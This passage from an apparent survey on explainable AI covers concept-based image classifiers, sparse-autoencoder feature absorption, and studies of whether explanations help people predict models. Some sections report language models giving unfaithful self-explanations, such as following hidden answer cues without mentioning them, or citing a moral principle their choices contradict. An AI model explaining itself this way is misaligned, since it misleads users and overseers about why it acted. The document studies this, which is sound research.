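*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier that calculates exactly how much each learned unit contributes to a class score. A sparse autoencoder sits inside the network, so the later layers receive only its reconstruction of the earlier layers' output. The autoencoder has 8,192 or 16,384 of these units, and at most 8, 16 or 32 can be active at each position in the image.

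The rest of the network uses an unusual kind of layer, known as B-cos. Each layer multiplies its input by a set of weights and adds no constant. The weights depend on the input, but for any one photograph they are fixed numbers, and the program can combine the weights of all the later layers into one weight per unit and position. This gives

class score = Σ contribution of unit k

contribution of unit k = Σ (weight × activation), added up over all positions

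Suppose a photograph of a school bus activates units for wheels, windows and yellow at 2, 3 and 1, and their weights for this photograph are 1.5, 0.2 and 0.4. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of 3.0, 0.6 and 0.4. These add up to a score of 4.0, so yellow accounts for 10% of it. In a published example, the share for yellow was 4.3%. The program can also apply the same arithmetic backwards from a unit to the pixels to show which parts of the photograph activated that unit.

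The design lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than three percentage points. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also deleted units in order of their contributions and found that the class score fell faster than when they ranked the units by earlier measures of importance. This is good evidence that the contributions identify units the classifier relies on. But deleting a unit that supplied 10% of a score may lower the score by more or less than 10%, because the weights of the other units can change too.

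Deleting only a few units in one layer made accuracy collapse. The researchers traced this to a small group of units that contribute to every decision. The classifier relies heavily on these units, but they do little to explain why it chose one class over another, just as "it has wings and a beak" does little to explain why a bird was classified as a song sparrow.

Knowing exactly how much a unit contributed also doesn't tell a user what the unit detects. The classifier labeled one photograph of basketball "volleyball", and the researchers described four units that contributed to both class scores as a ball, a jersey, a person with a shirt, and limbs. CLIP-Dissect named them "balls", "jerseys", "rugby" and "flexible", even though the researchers had picked the best of its top three suggestions for each unit. A user told that "rugby" contributed to the label "volleyball" would know the size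 of the unit's contribution but be wrong about what it had detected.

Thirty-eight volunteers rated how interpretable each unit was from the ten photographs that activated it most. They rated the discovered units well above the network's ordinary channels. The researchers also measured how consistently a unit highlights similar things in different photographs. The discovered units scored 0.37 and ordinary channels 0.09, where a random unit would score zero. Neither test could show that a unit fails to respond to something it should detect, because the volunteers saw only photographs that activated the unit strongly, and the consistency measure gives no weight to photographs that don't activate it.

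### One category, several units

Sparse autoencoders sometimes divide concepts differently from how people do. One unit for "mathematics" in a small autoencoder may become separate units for algebra and geometry in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in language models using the first letters of words. Spelling is a good test because the right answer is known for every word. In one autoencoder they found two units for words beginning with L, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter.

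They detected splits by training a simple classifier on the best single unit, then the best two, and so on. They counted a unit as part of the same category if adding it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. The second unit clearly helped for L but made little difference for N.

Chanin and colleagues note that splitting isn't necessarily a problem, since both L units are easy to recognise and a user may want the finer distinction. But splitting can change an explanation that shows only the largest contributions. If a bird classifier has one unit for ponds and another for the sea, each may rank below "beak" even though water contributes more than the beak in total. The same thing happened with the applicant's late payments, which were spread over two columns.

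### A general unit that stays silent

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a layer has two numbers, the first of which rises for any bird and the second only for song sparrows. A robin gives (1, 0) and a song sparrow gives (1, 1). Two sets of units can rebuild both photographs perfectly:

| | Direction of unit 1 | Direction of unit 2 | Active for a robin | Active for a song sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
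| Separate concepts | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Unit 1 | Units 1 and 2 |
| Absorption | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |

A person would prefer the first row, where unit 1 means "bird" and is active for both, but training favours the second because it needs fewer active units. The usual penalty on activations also favours the second row. If every direction has length 1, the penalty for the song sparrow is 1 + 1 = 2 with separate concepts and √2 ≈ 1.41 with absorption.

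Under absorption, unit 1 still looks like a "bird" unit. It responds to robins, ducks and eagles, and the photographs that activate it most strongly all show birds. But it doesn't respond to song sparrows, because unit 2 supplies the "bird" direction for them. An engineer who deleted unit 1 to test whether the classifier needs "bird" to recognise a song sparrow would see no effect, and could wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't need it.

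Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss when one concept occurs only together with another. They also produced absorption in a small simulation with four artificial concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the unit for the more general concept stopped responding whenever the specific one was present.

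The condition for absorption is that one class is a kind of another, as every song sparrow is a bird. The broader classes in a taxonomy, which make explanations short and familiar, are therefore especially likely to have units with gaps. Chanin and colleagues tested only language models, so their results don't show how often this happens in image classifiers.

### The unit that missed "short"

Their main example comes from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Unit 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. It responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short". Unit 1085 responded to "short" and variants such as "SHORT".

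The researchers then checked whether unit 1085 had taken over the function of unit 6510. They trained a linear classifier to recognise words beginning with S and compared its direction with those of the two units. Unit 1085's direction matched the classifier's only about a fifth as well as unit 6510's did, but unit 1085 was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching off unit 1085 damaged the model's ability to give the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other unit did. When the researchers removed only the "starts with S" part of unit 1085's direction and repeated the test, the effect almost disappeared.

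Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in larger autoencoders and in those with fewer active units, and no setting eliminated it. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general unit does not activate at all and one specific unit clearly replaces it.

### Testing a label beyond its best examples

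The examples that activate a unit most strongly reveal little about how often it fails to respond to inputs that fit its label. Suppose 1,000 words in a test set begin with S, and a unit labelled "starts with S" responds to 700 of them and to 50 other words. Its precision is 700/750 = 0.93 and its recall is 700/1,000 = 0.70. The ten words that activate it most could all begin with S whether its recall was 0.70 or 0.99.

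Chanin and colleagues ran this kind of test for all 26 letters on words they had not used to train the linear classifiers. No autoencoder's units matched the linear classifiers' F1 scores. In autoencoders with few active units, the letter units tended to have high precision and low recall, so their responses were usually correct but they missed many words they should have responded to. Autoencoders with many active units tended to have letter units with low precision and high recall.

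The test needs correct labels, which are easy to produce for spelling but take a lot of work for concepts such as "streaked breast". An engineer who has labelled enough photographs to measure recall could also use them to train a linear classifier for the concept, which worked better than any single unit in the spelling tests. Autoencoders are more useful for suggesting concepts nobody had thought to label, provided someone checks the suggestions. When Hill and colleagues' volunteers checked automatic names against photographs, they found the named thing in only slightly more than half of the photographs.

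### Plausible reasons and actual causes

A language model can classify a loan applicant from a written description and add, "Refused because of three missed payments." The reason is plausible if it makes sense to the applicant, and faithful if the missed payments led to the refusal. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) cites earlier findings that such self-explanations convince people, but adds that it is unclear whether they describe how the model behaves. A model's training text includes many accounts of why banks refuse loans, and the model could produce this reason from those accounts alone.

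Controlled changes to the input, like those that could distinguish the two banks' loan classifiers, can help to separate plausible reasons from actual causes. Some invented results from changing one fact at a time:

| Change to the description | Decision |
|---|---|
| None | Refused |
| No missed payments instead of three | Refused |
| A different postcode | Granted |

The second row counts against the stated reason, because the model refuses the applicant even without the missed payments. The last row shows that the postcode affected the decision, although the explanation omitted it, and that three missed payments alone were not enough for a refusal. If the model had refused both altered versions, either fact might still have been enough on its own, and the engineer would have had to change both together to find out.

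*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and different explanations for the same input, so a decision that changes from one version to another may have changed by chance. The engineer should therefore run each version many times and compare the refusal rates. The paper also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate. The request for reasons should therefore be the same in every run, and the results may not apply to a model that classifies without explaining itself.

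Miles Turpin and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2023. They added cues that pushed language models towards particular answers, for example by arranging sample questions so that the right answer was always the first option. The models followed the cues but seldom mentioned them in their reasoning. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested whether models behaved consistently with their own explanations, such as lists of the words that mattered, and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

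### Decisions that cite a written policy

Content moderation systems often explain a decision by naming a category from a written policy, such as "hate speech", but the category may reveal little about what the system counts as a violation. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes OpenAI's moderation tool, which gives a post a score for each category. Users can see the categories but not the cutoff score at which a post counts as a violation.

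Other systems can quote the policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers first had a model judge a post, then asked it for a short explanation and the exact policy excerpts that had led to its decision. A program can easily check that the excerpts appear in the policy, but this does not show that they influenced the decision. The model chose them after deciding, so it could have searched the policy for a rule that fit.

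When a moderation model receives its written policy as part of the input, an engineer can easily test whether a cited rule affects the model's decision. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, receives a policy and a post and returns the probability that the post violates the policy. An engineer could delete the cited rule, run the model again and see whether the probability falls. If it stays the same, the model may be relying on another rule, or on a general idea of offensive content that it learned in training.

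### Explanations that help other models predict

Researchers can also use controlled changes to test an explanation's simulatability by asking for predictions about a slightly different case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

The models answered yes-or-no questions about people described in words, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Six of the seven datasets were tables of data about people, and the seventh contained moral dilemmas about car accidents. For each case, the researchers found another in the same dataset that differed in at most two variables, which gave 7,000 pairs. Using real cases avoided impossible combinations, such as those created by filling in each variable independently.

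Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as predictors. Each saw the first case, the answer to it and the second case, and predicted the answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

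If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is 0.10/0.30 = 33%. Explanations improved accuracy for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, with normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The normalised gain was largest for diabetes, at 42.8%, and smallest for the moral dilemmas, at 6.0%.

Some explanations were seriously misleading. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The stated principle would have given the same answer both times, so it cannot be the whole reason for either model's choices.

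When models predicted income, their explanations were more often misleading if the two cases differed in education or occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect, so the misleading explanations did not usually come from leaving out the use of sensitive traits. Mayne and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble describing how they used the most relevant variables.

Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the remaining errors. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the real predictors.

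An explanation might also help simply because it contains sensible information about heart disease or income. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family:

| Family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
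| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation was better than other models' explanations, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the advantage was small, since other models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the gain without access to the process that produced the answer. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasons that many models would give for the same answer.

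Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps prediction, but an unfaithful explanation can also help. The surrogate that refused loan applicants under 21 predicted every decision in its group, even though the classifier never received applicants' ages. The test Mayne and colleagues use is harder to pass because it uses changed cases, but an explanation could still pass by naming something that usually varies with the real cause.

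### Attributions put into words

A program can also turn the output of an attribution method into a sentence. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared such sentences with reasons that language models wrote themselves. The task was reading comprehension, in which a model gives a short answer from a passage instead of choosing between fixed classes. They made 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage, and tested three small models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

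An attribution method related to Shapley values found the sentence and the word in the passage that had most influenced each answer. A fixed template then produced text such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the sentence itself. In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the result more fluently. The models' own reasons came either as step-by-step reasoning before the answer or as a justification after it. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to the second question. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

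| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

A single word was useless, and fluent wording did not help. For Llama, the most influential sentence also did much better than a randomly chosen one, which added only 4.5 points, so the attribution identified something useful.

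However, these gains may have more to do with the passage than with the model. In the formal description of the experiment, the predictor sees the passage, but the published prompts leave it out. An explanation that quotes a sentence would then give the predictor facts it needs to answer the second question on its own. In one original sentence, the engineer Arthur Woolf invented a method in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. The fluent rewrite kept only the patent, so it would not help with a question about 1804.

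When the predictor received Llama's step-by-step reasoning but had to predict the other two models' answers, the gain was still 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information specific to the model. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, Llama's step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9 points, but the most influential sentence added only 3.9, so the value of a verbal attribution depends heavily on the predictor.

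### More confidence, little more accuracy

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a second study by the same researchers, included people. It used yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Hong and Roth collected answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, then altered the questions to make seven sets of follow-up questions. Language models wrote three of the sets. The other four changed a premise, replaced a key term, changed a word such as "all" to "some", or added relevant facts.

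Two language models first acted as predictors. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average for the weaker model, GPT-3.5, and by about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. Step-by-step reasoning and later justifications helped about equally, unlike in the reading task. But the predictors could decline to guess, and the study counted this as wrong.

Much of the improvement came from answering more questions. In one condition, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy rose from 62.2% to 80.7%, while the share of questions it answered rose from 74.5% to 91.0%. Its accuracy on those answered questions rose only from 83.5% to 88.6%. If random guesses with even odds had replaced the missing answers, overall accuracy would have risen from about 75% to 85%, a gain of 10 points instead of 18.5.

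The 28 human participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently. They predicted GPT-4's answers to altered versions of 50 questions and had to answer every question. They predicted once without the explanation and again after reading it, rating their confidence from 1 to 5 each time.

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
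| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changed premise | 36% | 40% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed "all", "some" and similar words | 82% | 84% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. With 100 predictions in each row, the improvement is about 15 more correct answers out of 700. It could easily be due to chance or to seeing the same questions a second time. The gain in accuracy is far too small to justify the increase in confidence, though seeing the questions again may have contributed to that increase too.

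Hong and Roth also read the participants' reasons for their predictions. Explanations helped when they contained a rule that applied directly to the new question, and helped less when the new question changed a condition they had not covered. Sometimes a convincing detail led people to replace a correct prediction with a wrong one. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took this to mean that the model would treat police work as dangerous.

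## Whether people predict the classifier better

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its outputs in cases she has not seen. Simulatability tests check this by having people predict outputs with and without explanations. These tests are hard to design because people can often predict a classifier well without understanding it.

### How a prediction test works

In a simple test of the bird classifier, a participant first predicts the labels for a set of photographs without any help. She then studies other photographs, each with the classifier's label and an explanation. Finally, she predicts the labels for a new set, again without explanations:

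gain = share predicted correctly at the end − share predicted correctly at the start

The final test photographs come without explanations because an explanation can give away the answer. For example, a participant with a field guide who read "streaked breast, brown crown" could predict the label "song sparrow" without having learned anything about the classifier.

Part of the gain comes from practice and from seeing the classifier's labels. A second group should therefore study the same photographs and labels without explanations. If the group with explanations improves by 12 percentage points and the group without them improves by 9, the explanations account for only 3 points.

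In another version, called counterfactual simulation, the participant sees a photograph with the classifier's label, then predicts the label for an altered copy, perhaps with a lawn in place of the pond. The two pictures differ in only one respect, so this tests more closely whether she knows what the label depends on.

### Predicting the bird instead of the classifier

Suppose the classifier is right about 90 of 100 photographs. A birdwatcher who names every bird correctly will predict 90 of its outputs, even if she has never thought about how it works. To make her knowledge of birds less useful, researchers can choose test photographs so that the classifier is wrong about half of them. The table shows how she would do on each set, and how she would do if an explanation also taught her to foresee 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

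| | Ordinary photographs | Half misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Names every bird correctly | 90% | 50% |
| Also foresees 40% of the mistakes | 94% | 70% |

The second set shows much more clearly that she has learned something about the classifier. But a gain of 20 points overstates how much the explanation would help in ordinary use, where mistakes are rare.

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal took precautions of this kind in a 2020 study that influenced many later ones. They tested five kinds of explanation, including LIME, on classifiers for movie reviews and for a table of personal data, using both new and altered inputs. Explanations clearly helped participants predict the classifier in very few cases. LIME helped with the table, and explanations based on typical examples helped with altered inputs. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help.

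In 2022, Julien Colin and colleagues tested several kinds of heat map with 1,150 participants, who had to detect a classifier's bias, learn how it told apart things that untrained people cannot, or understand its mistakes. The benefit varied widely between these tasks, so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on another. A heat map also shows where the classifier responded but not what it responded to there, which is a reason to try named concepts.

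### Eight, sixteen or thirty-two concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested explanations that use named concepts on 125 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each explanation was a weighted sum of the concepts in a photograph. In the example from the instructions, the score for "golf course" starts at 3.71. Grass adds 2.61, sky 1.85 and a person 1.03, while a building subtracts 1.94, a wall 1.75 and a road 0.87.

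A photograph with only grass and sky therefore scores 3.71 + 2.61 + 1.85 = 8.17. If the participant overlooks the grass, the score falls to 5.56, and another scene may then score higher.

Three groups of participants ticked the concepts they could see in each photograph, from a list of 8, 16 or 32. A program used the ticks to calculate scores for four scenes, which appeared only as letters, and participants then chose the scene they thought the classifier had predicted. A fourth group saw ten photographs that the classifier had assigned to each scene instead of concepts. The group with 32 concepts had 50 members, who judged five photographs each instead of ten because the full set made the study too long and overwhelming. The other groups had 25 members each.

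| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% ± 27.7 | 64.8% ± 23.9 | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% ± 28.5 | 63.2% ± 26.9 | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% ± 24.9 | 63.6% ± 22.2 | 46.2 seconds |
| Ten examples per scene | – | 60.0% ± 30.2 | 11.6 seconds |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. The first column gives the share of a photograph's concepts that participants ticked. It does not count false alarms, so someone who ticked every box would score 100%.

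People recognised fewer concepts when they had more to check, but the accuracy of their predictions hardly changed, possibly because many of the extra concepts carried little weight. In a sample screen with 32 concepts, the weights for one scene ranged in size from 2.73 for "skyscraper" to 0.07 for "mountain". Overlooking a mountain would rarely change which scene had the highest score.

The lead of concepts over examples is also very uncertain. With 25 people and ten photographs each, 64.8% is 162 correct predictions out of 250, and 60.0% is 150. If the standard deviations describe differences between participants, the standard error of the 4.8-point lead is

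√(23.9²/25 + 30.2²/25) ≈ 7.7 points

The data are therefore compatible with concepts being anywhere from about 10 points worse than examples to about 20 points better. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that concepts offer little or no advantage, but a study of this size could easily have missed a useful advantage. The fall in recognition when the number of concepts rises from 8 to 32 is better supported. It is 14.9 points, more than twice its standard error of about 6.6 on the same assumption.

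The two kinds of prediction are not quite comparable either. For the concept groups, the researchers counted the scene that scored highest according to the participants' ticks, rather than the participants' own final choices. They also used only photographs for which the weighted sum would match the classifier if every tick were right, so perfect recognition would have given 100%. The drop from 100% to 64.8% therefore came from people misjudging concepts. On other photographs, errors in the weighted sum would reduce accuracy further.

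No group made predictions without an explanation, but because the scenes were identified only by letters, such a group would have had to guess and would have been right about 25% of the time. Participants clearly learned something from both the concepts and the examples. Some of what they learned may have been only which scene each letter stood for. A participant who realises that scene B is a bedroom can then use her own knowledge of bedrooms to recognise them.

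After making their predictions, participants saw a chart of how fidelity rose with the number of concepts and chose the explanation size they preferred from five options. 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32, 6% chose 64, and the remaining 12% chose 4. So 94% chose 32 or fewer, and 73% chose 16 or fewer. The recommended limit of 32 depends partly on the options, since there was nothing between 32 and 64. A designer guided by these preferences would probably aim for 8 to 16 concepts.

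### Beer reviews and news stories

Later work tested concepts that nobody had chosen in advance. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECO-Concept, a text classifier that finds 20 concepts during training and computes its label from them. Each concept is a pattern of attention to certain words. A language model summarises the pattern, then marks the words in new texts that fit its summary. Training penalises the classifier when its attention differs from these marks, which pushes it towards concepts that a reader could put into words.

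The researchers recruited 24 people online and used 20 beer reviews and 20 news stories. The classifier sorted the reviews into positive and negative, and the stories into four topics. Participants first classified the texts themselves. They then saw an explanation from ECO-Concept or one of three earlier methods, predicted the classifier's output and rated their confidence out of 5.

| Explanation | Correct, beer | Confidence, beer | Correct, news | Confidence, news |
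|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

These gains look far larger than those for photographs, but the test was much easier. Participants saw the explanation beside the text whose label they had to predict. The explanation showed how much each concept contributed to each class, so they could find the answer by checking which class had the larger contributions.

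The results for beer suggest that many did so. Sun and colleagues chose texts on which each classifier was right 80% to 90% of the time, so someone who judged every review correctly would have matched the classifier in at most 18 of the 20 cases. With ECO-Concept, participants matched it 98.3% of the time, so they must have given the classifier's answer even in most of the cases it got wrong. The explanations evidently convey what the classifier decided, but this does not show that a reader could predict its decision on the next review.

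The first row is also a weak control, because participants were classifying the texts at that stage and had no reason to think about the classifier. The results also don't establish that ECO-Concept is better than Cockatiel. Three people judged each text, so each method's figure is based on about 60 answers, and ECO-Concept leads by one answer for beer and two for news.

### Language models in place of participants

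Comparing many methods with human participants is expensive. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses language models instead, in a test that avoids several of these problems. The simulated participant, usually GPT-4o-mini, reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class. In most versions it then studies 20 texts with the classifier's labels. Finally, it predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts, without explanations. The classifier had mislabelled half of the 40 texts, so a participant that always gave the correct label would score only about 50%. More than 23,000 runs with GPT-4o-mini cost about $7.

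The texts were short biographies, film reviews and tweets. For the biographies, the classifier had to name the person's occupation. When the simulated participants saw the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference. Poché and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini, which simulated the participants, ignored the concepts and classified the texts itself, for example by answering "surgeon" when a biography described a surgeon.

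Poché and colleagues therefore replaced the class names with codes such as "Class_0", and explanations then improved the predictions. But part of this improvement may come from the simulated participants decoding the labels. One concept's strongest words were "nurses", "nurse", "nursing", "emergency" and "obstetrics". A language model that learns that this concept counts towards Class_7 can guess that Class_7 means "nurse" and go back to classifying the biographies itself. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated participants did not understand the classifier.

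The test was mainly meant to rank methods of finding concepts. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each text as a sum of concepts and never subtracts one, ranked first. With GPT-4o-mini, two older statistical methods ranked below giving no explanation. A poor set of concepts may therefore be worse than none, at least for a reader who takes it seriously.

These rankings are useful to designers only if people would produce similar ones. Poché and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, and all three language models put the same method first. They also cite Francesco Bombassei De Bona and colleagues, who found that language models' results in user studies correlated strongly with people's. But Poché and colleagues did not run their own test with people, and they concede that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the methods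 the same way. Agreement among three language models is weak evidence that people would agree too, because the models may share tendencies that people lack. In Hong and Roth's tests of self-explanations, language models gained far more than people did, although only the language models could decline to answer.

Sun and colleagues asked 42 people how much they agreed with a language model's summaries of the concepts, and another 21 how much they agreed with the words it had marked. Average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.7 out of 5 for every dataset. These ratings support using language models to judge whether a concept is easy to describe, but they don't show that people and language models would make the same predictions. People may also accept a summary they wouldn't have written themselves.

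### How specific the terms should be

A long list of concepts is only one way to overload a reader. The terms can also be too fine to recognise or too broad to be informative. Suppose a loan classifier refuses the 40 applicants in 100 who have paid a mortgage late, and ignores late card payments. Another 20 applicants have paid only a card late. A clerk who learns that the classifier refuses people with "missed payments" has a rule that agrees with it in 80 cases. "Late mortgage payments" agrees in all 100, but the clerk may find it harder to pick these out in a file:

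| Term in the explanation | Rule agrees with classifier | Clerk applies rule correctly | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 80% | 95% | 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 77% |
| Late mortgage payments | 100% | 75% | 75% |

The clerk predicts the classifier slightly more accurately with the broad term. If an improved layout of the file lets the clerk apply the specific rule correctly 90% of the time, the specific term gives the more accurate predictions, by 13 points. Which level of detail works better depends on how the classifier divides the cases and on what its users can recognise.

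Similarly, in crowdsourced experiments on granularity, a balance between coarse and fine-grained explanations helped people estimate a model's predictions. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that always favours the more general term, such as the one in Trepan Reloaded.

Poché and colleagues compared specific and general wording more directly, though with simulated participants. One version of their explanations described each concept by the five words that activated it most, such as "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel". The other used a short label that OpenAI's o1 had proposed for the task. The lists of words usually led to better predictions. The program chose each concept's label from o1's list by checking which of o1's sample sentences activated the concept most, so some labels may have been wrong, and this may explain the difference better than how specific the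 wording was. Some concepts also don't fit any label, such as one whose top words were "faith", "elizabeth", "henry", "kelly" and "london".

Their design also shows that a system with a large vocabulary can still give short explanations. They tried as many as 500 concepts and often got the best results with a high number, but each prompt included only those that accounted for more than 5% of the total importance for some class. The limit Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend applies to the concepts a person has to check, so a system could keep hundreds and show a dozen, though the user would then depend on it to pick the right ones.

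*CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) compares generic and task-specific concepts for explaining how a classifier labels photographs. An expert describes a concept in words, and an image generator produces pictures of it. A program then measures how close a photograph is to those pictures in the classifier's internal representation. For snakes, the paper compares the generic concept "chequered" with "elongated chequered reptile". The generic concept did badly, partly because the standard pictures of "chequered" showed things like clothing. No people took part in this comparison, which measured how well the concept scores matched the answers the researchers expected. "Elongated chequered reptile" also comes close to naming the snake, so a match with snake photographs is not surprising and is weak evidence of why the classifier chose that label.

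### Liking an explanation and learning from it

When Chiaburu and colleagues tested their explanations on people, most of those who saw them approved of them, but the measured benefit was small. The analysis covered 75 participants, who each identified the species of ten wild bees with the help of a classifier's suggestions. Of these, 34 also saw concepts that an insect expert had proposed, such as "fuzzy orange" or "smooth shiny dark brown". This group got 8.24 bees right on average, compared with 8.05 for the others. The difference of 0.19 is a little over half its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. About 62% of those who saw the concepts said these helped them understand causes, and about two thirds thought most people would quickly learn to understand the concepts.

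The bee task also scores participants on naming the right bee, so it is not a simulatability test. A participant who rejects a wrong suggestion and names the right bee earns a point, but the same answer would be a mistake if she were predicting the classifier. An explanation can improve one score and lower the other, for instance by teaching people to identify bees themselves, so that they stop thinking about the classifier.

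Concepts can also be easy to recognise without helping people predict. Sun and colleagues showed participants four examples with highlighted words, three from one concept and one from another, and asked them to find the odd one out. For the beer reviews, people succeeded 48% of the time with Concept-Shap's concepts and 50% with ProtoTEx's. But when they predicted the classifier's answers, they were right 95.0% of the time with ProtoTEx and 83.3% with Concept-Shap, a difference of seven answers out of 60. ProtoTEx's explanations apparently made the classifier's answer easier to infer.

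Users' confidence is no better a guide to whether an explanation helps. Every explanation of a beer review raised accuracy but lowered average confidence. Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident with almost no gain in accuracy. In either case, a designer who chose the explanation that made users most confident could end up with the less useful one.

People also like explanations for reasons unrelated to prediction. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer concepts to heat maps and examples because concepts resemble the way people reason. In their own experiment, participants who saw examples worked faster than any of the concept groups, and their predictions were not clearly worse.

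A familiar explanation may add the least, because people would have assumed the same thing without it. Suppose the bird classifier labels almost any bird on water a duck. The explanation "duck, because of the broad bill and webbed feet" sounds sensible, but a user who reads it will still predict "duck" for ducks and "gull" for gulls. She may well give "duck, because of the water" a low rating, since it sounds like a poor reason. Yet only this explanation would lead her to predict, correctly, that the classifier will call a gull on a pond a duck.

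## Whether people notice when the explanation or the classifier is wrong

A user who reads "duck, because of the webbed feet" may need to catch any of three errors. The label may be wrong because the bird is a gull. The label may be right but depend on an irrelevant cue, such as the pond behind the duck. Or the explanation may name webbed feet when the classifier never used them.

### How a familiar word hides each error

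An explanation that uses a familiar word can make a wrong label harder to notice, because the feature it names often belongs to the correct class too. If a classifier mislabels a gull and cites its webbed feet, a user who checks the photograph will find them and may not look at the bill.

A broad term in an explanation can hide an irrelevant cue. If "waterbird features" covers webbed feet, a broad bill and open water, most users will take it as a description of the bird. If the explanation listed "water" separately, they could at least ask whether a duck on a lawn would get the same label.

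An explanation can fit a photograph without describing the classifier. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) cites an experiment in which Raman and colleagues completely masked the part of a photograph that showed a concept. Concept bottleneck models could still predict the concept. Without the mask, the same prediction would have looked correct.

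A user has to know something about birds to notice a wrong label. She can notice that the classifier used an irrelevant cue only if the explanation names the cue and she recognises that it is irrelevant. Users can seldom tell that an explanation is unfaithful just by reading it, so someone has to rerun the classifier on changed inputs.

### Sixty railway scenes

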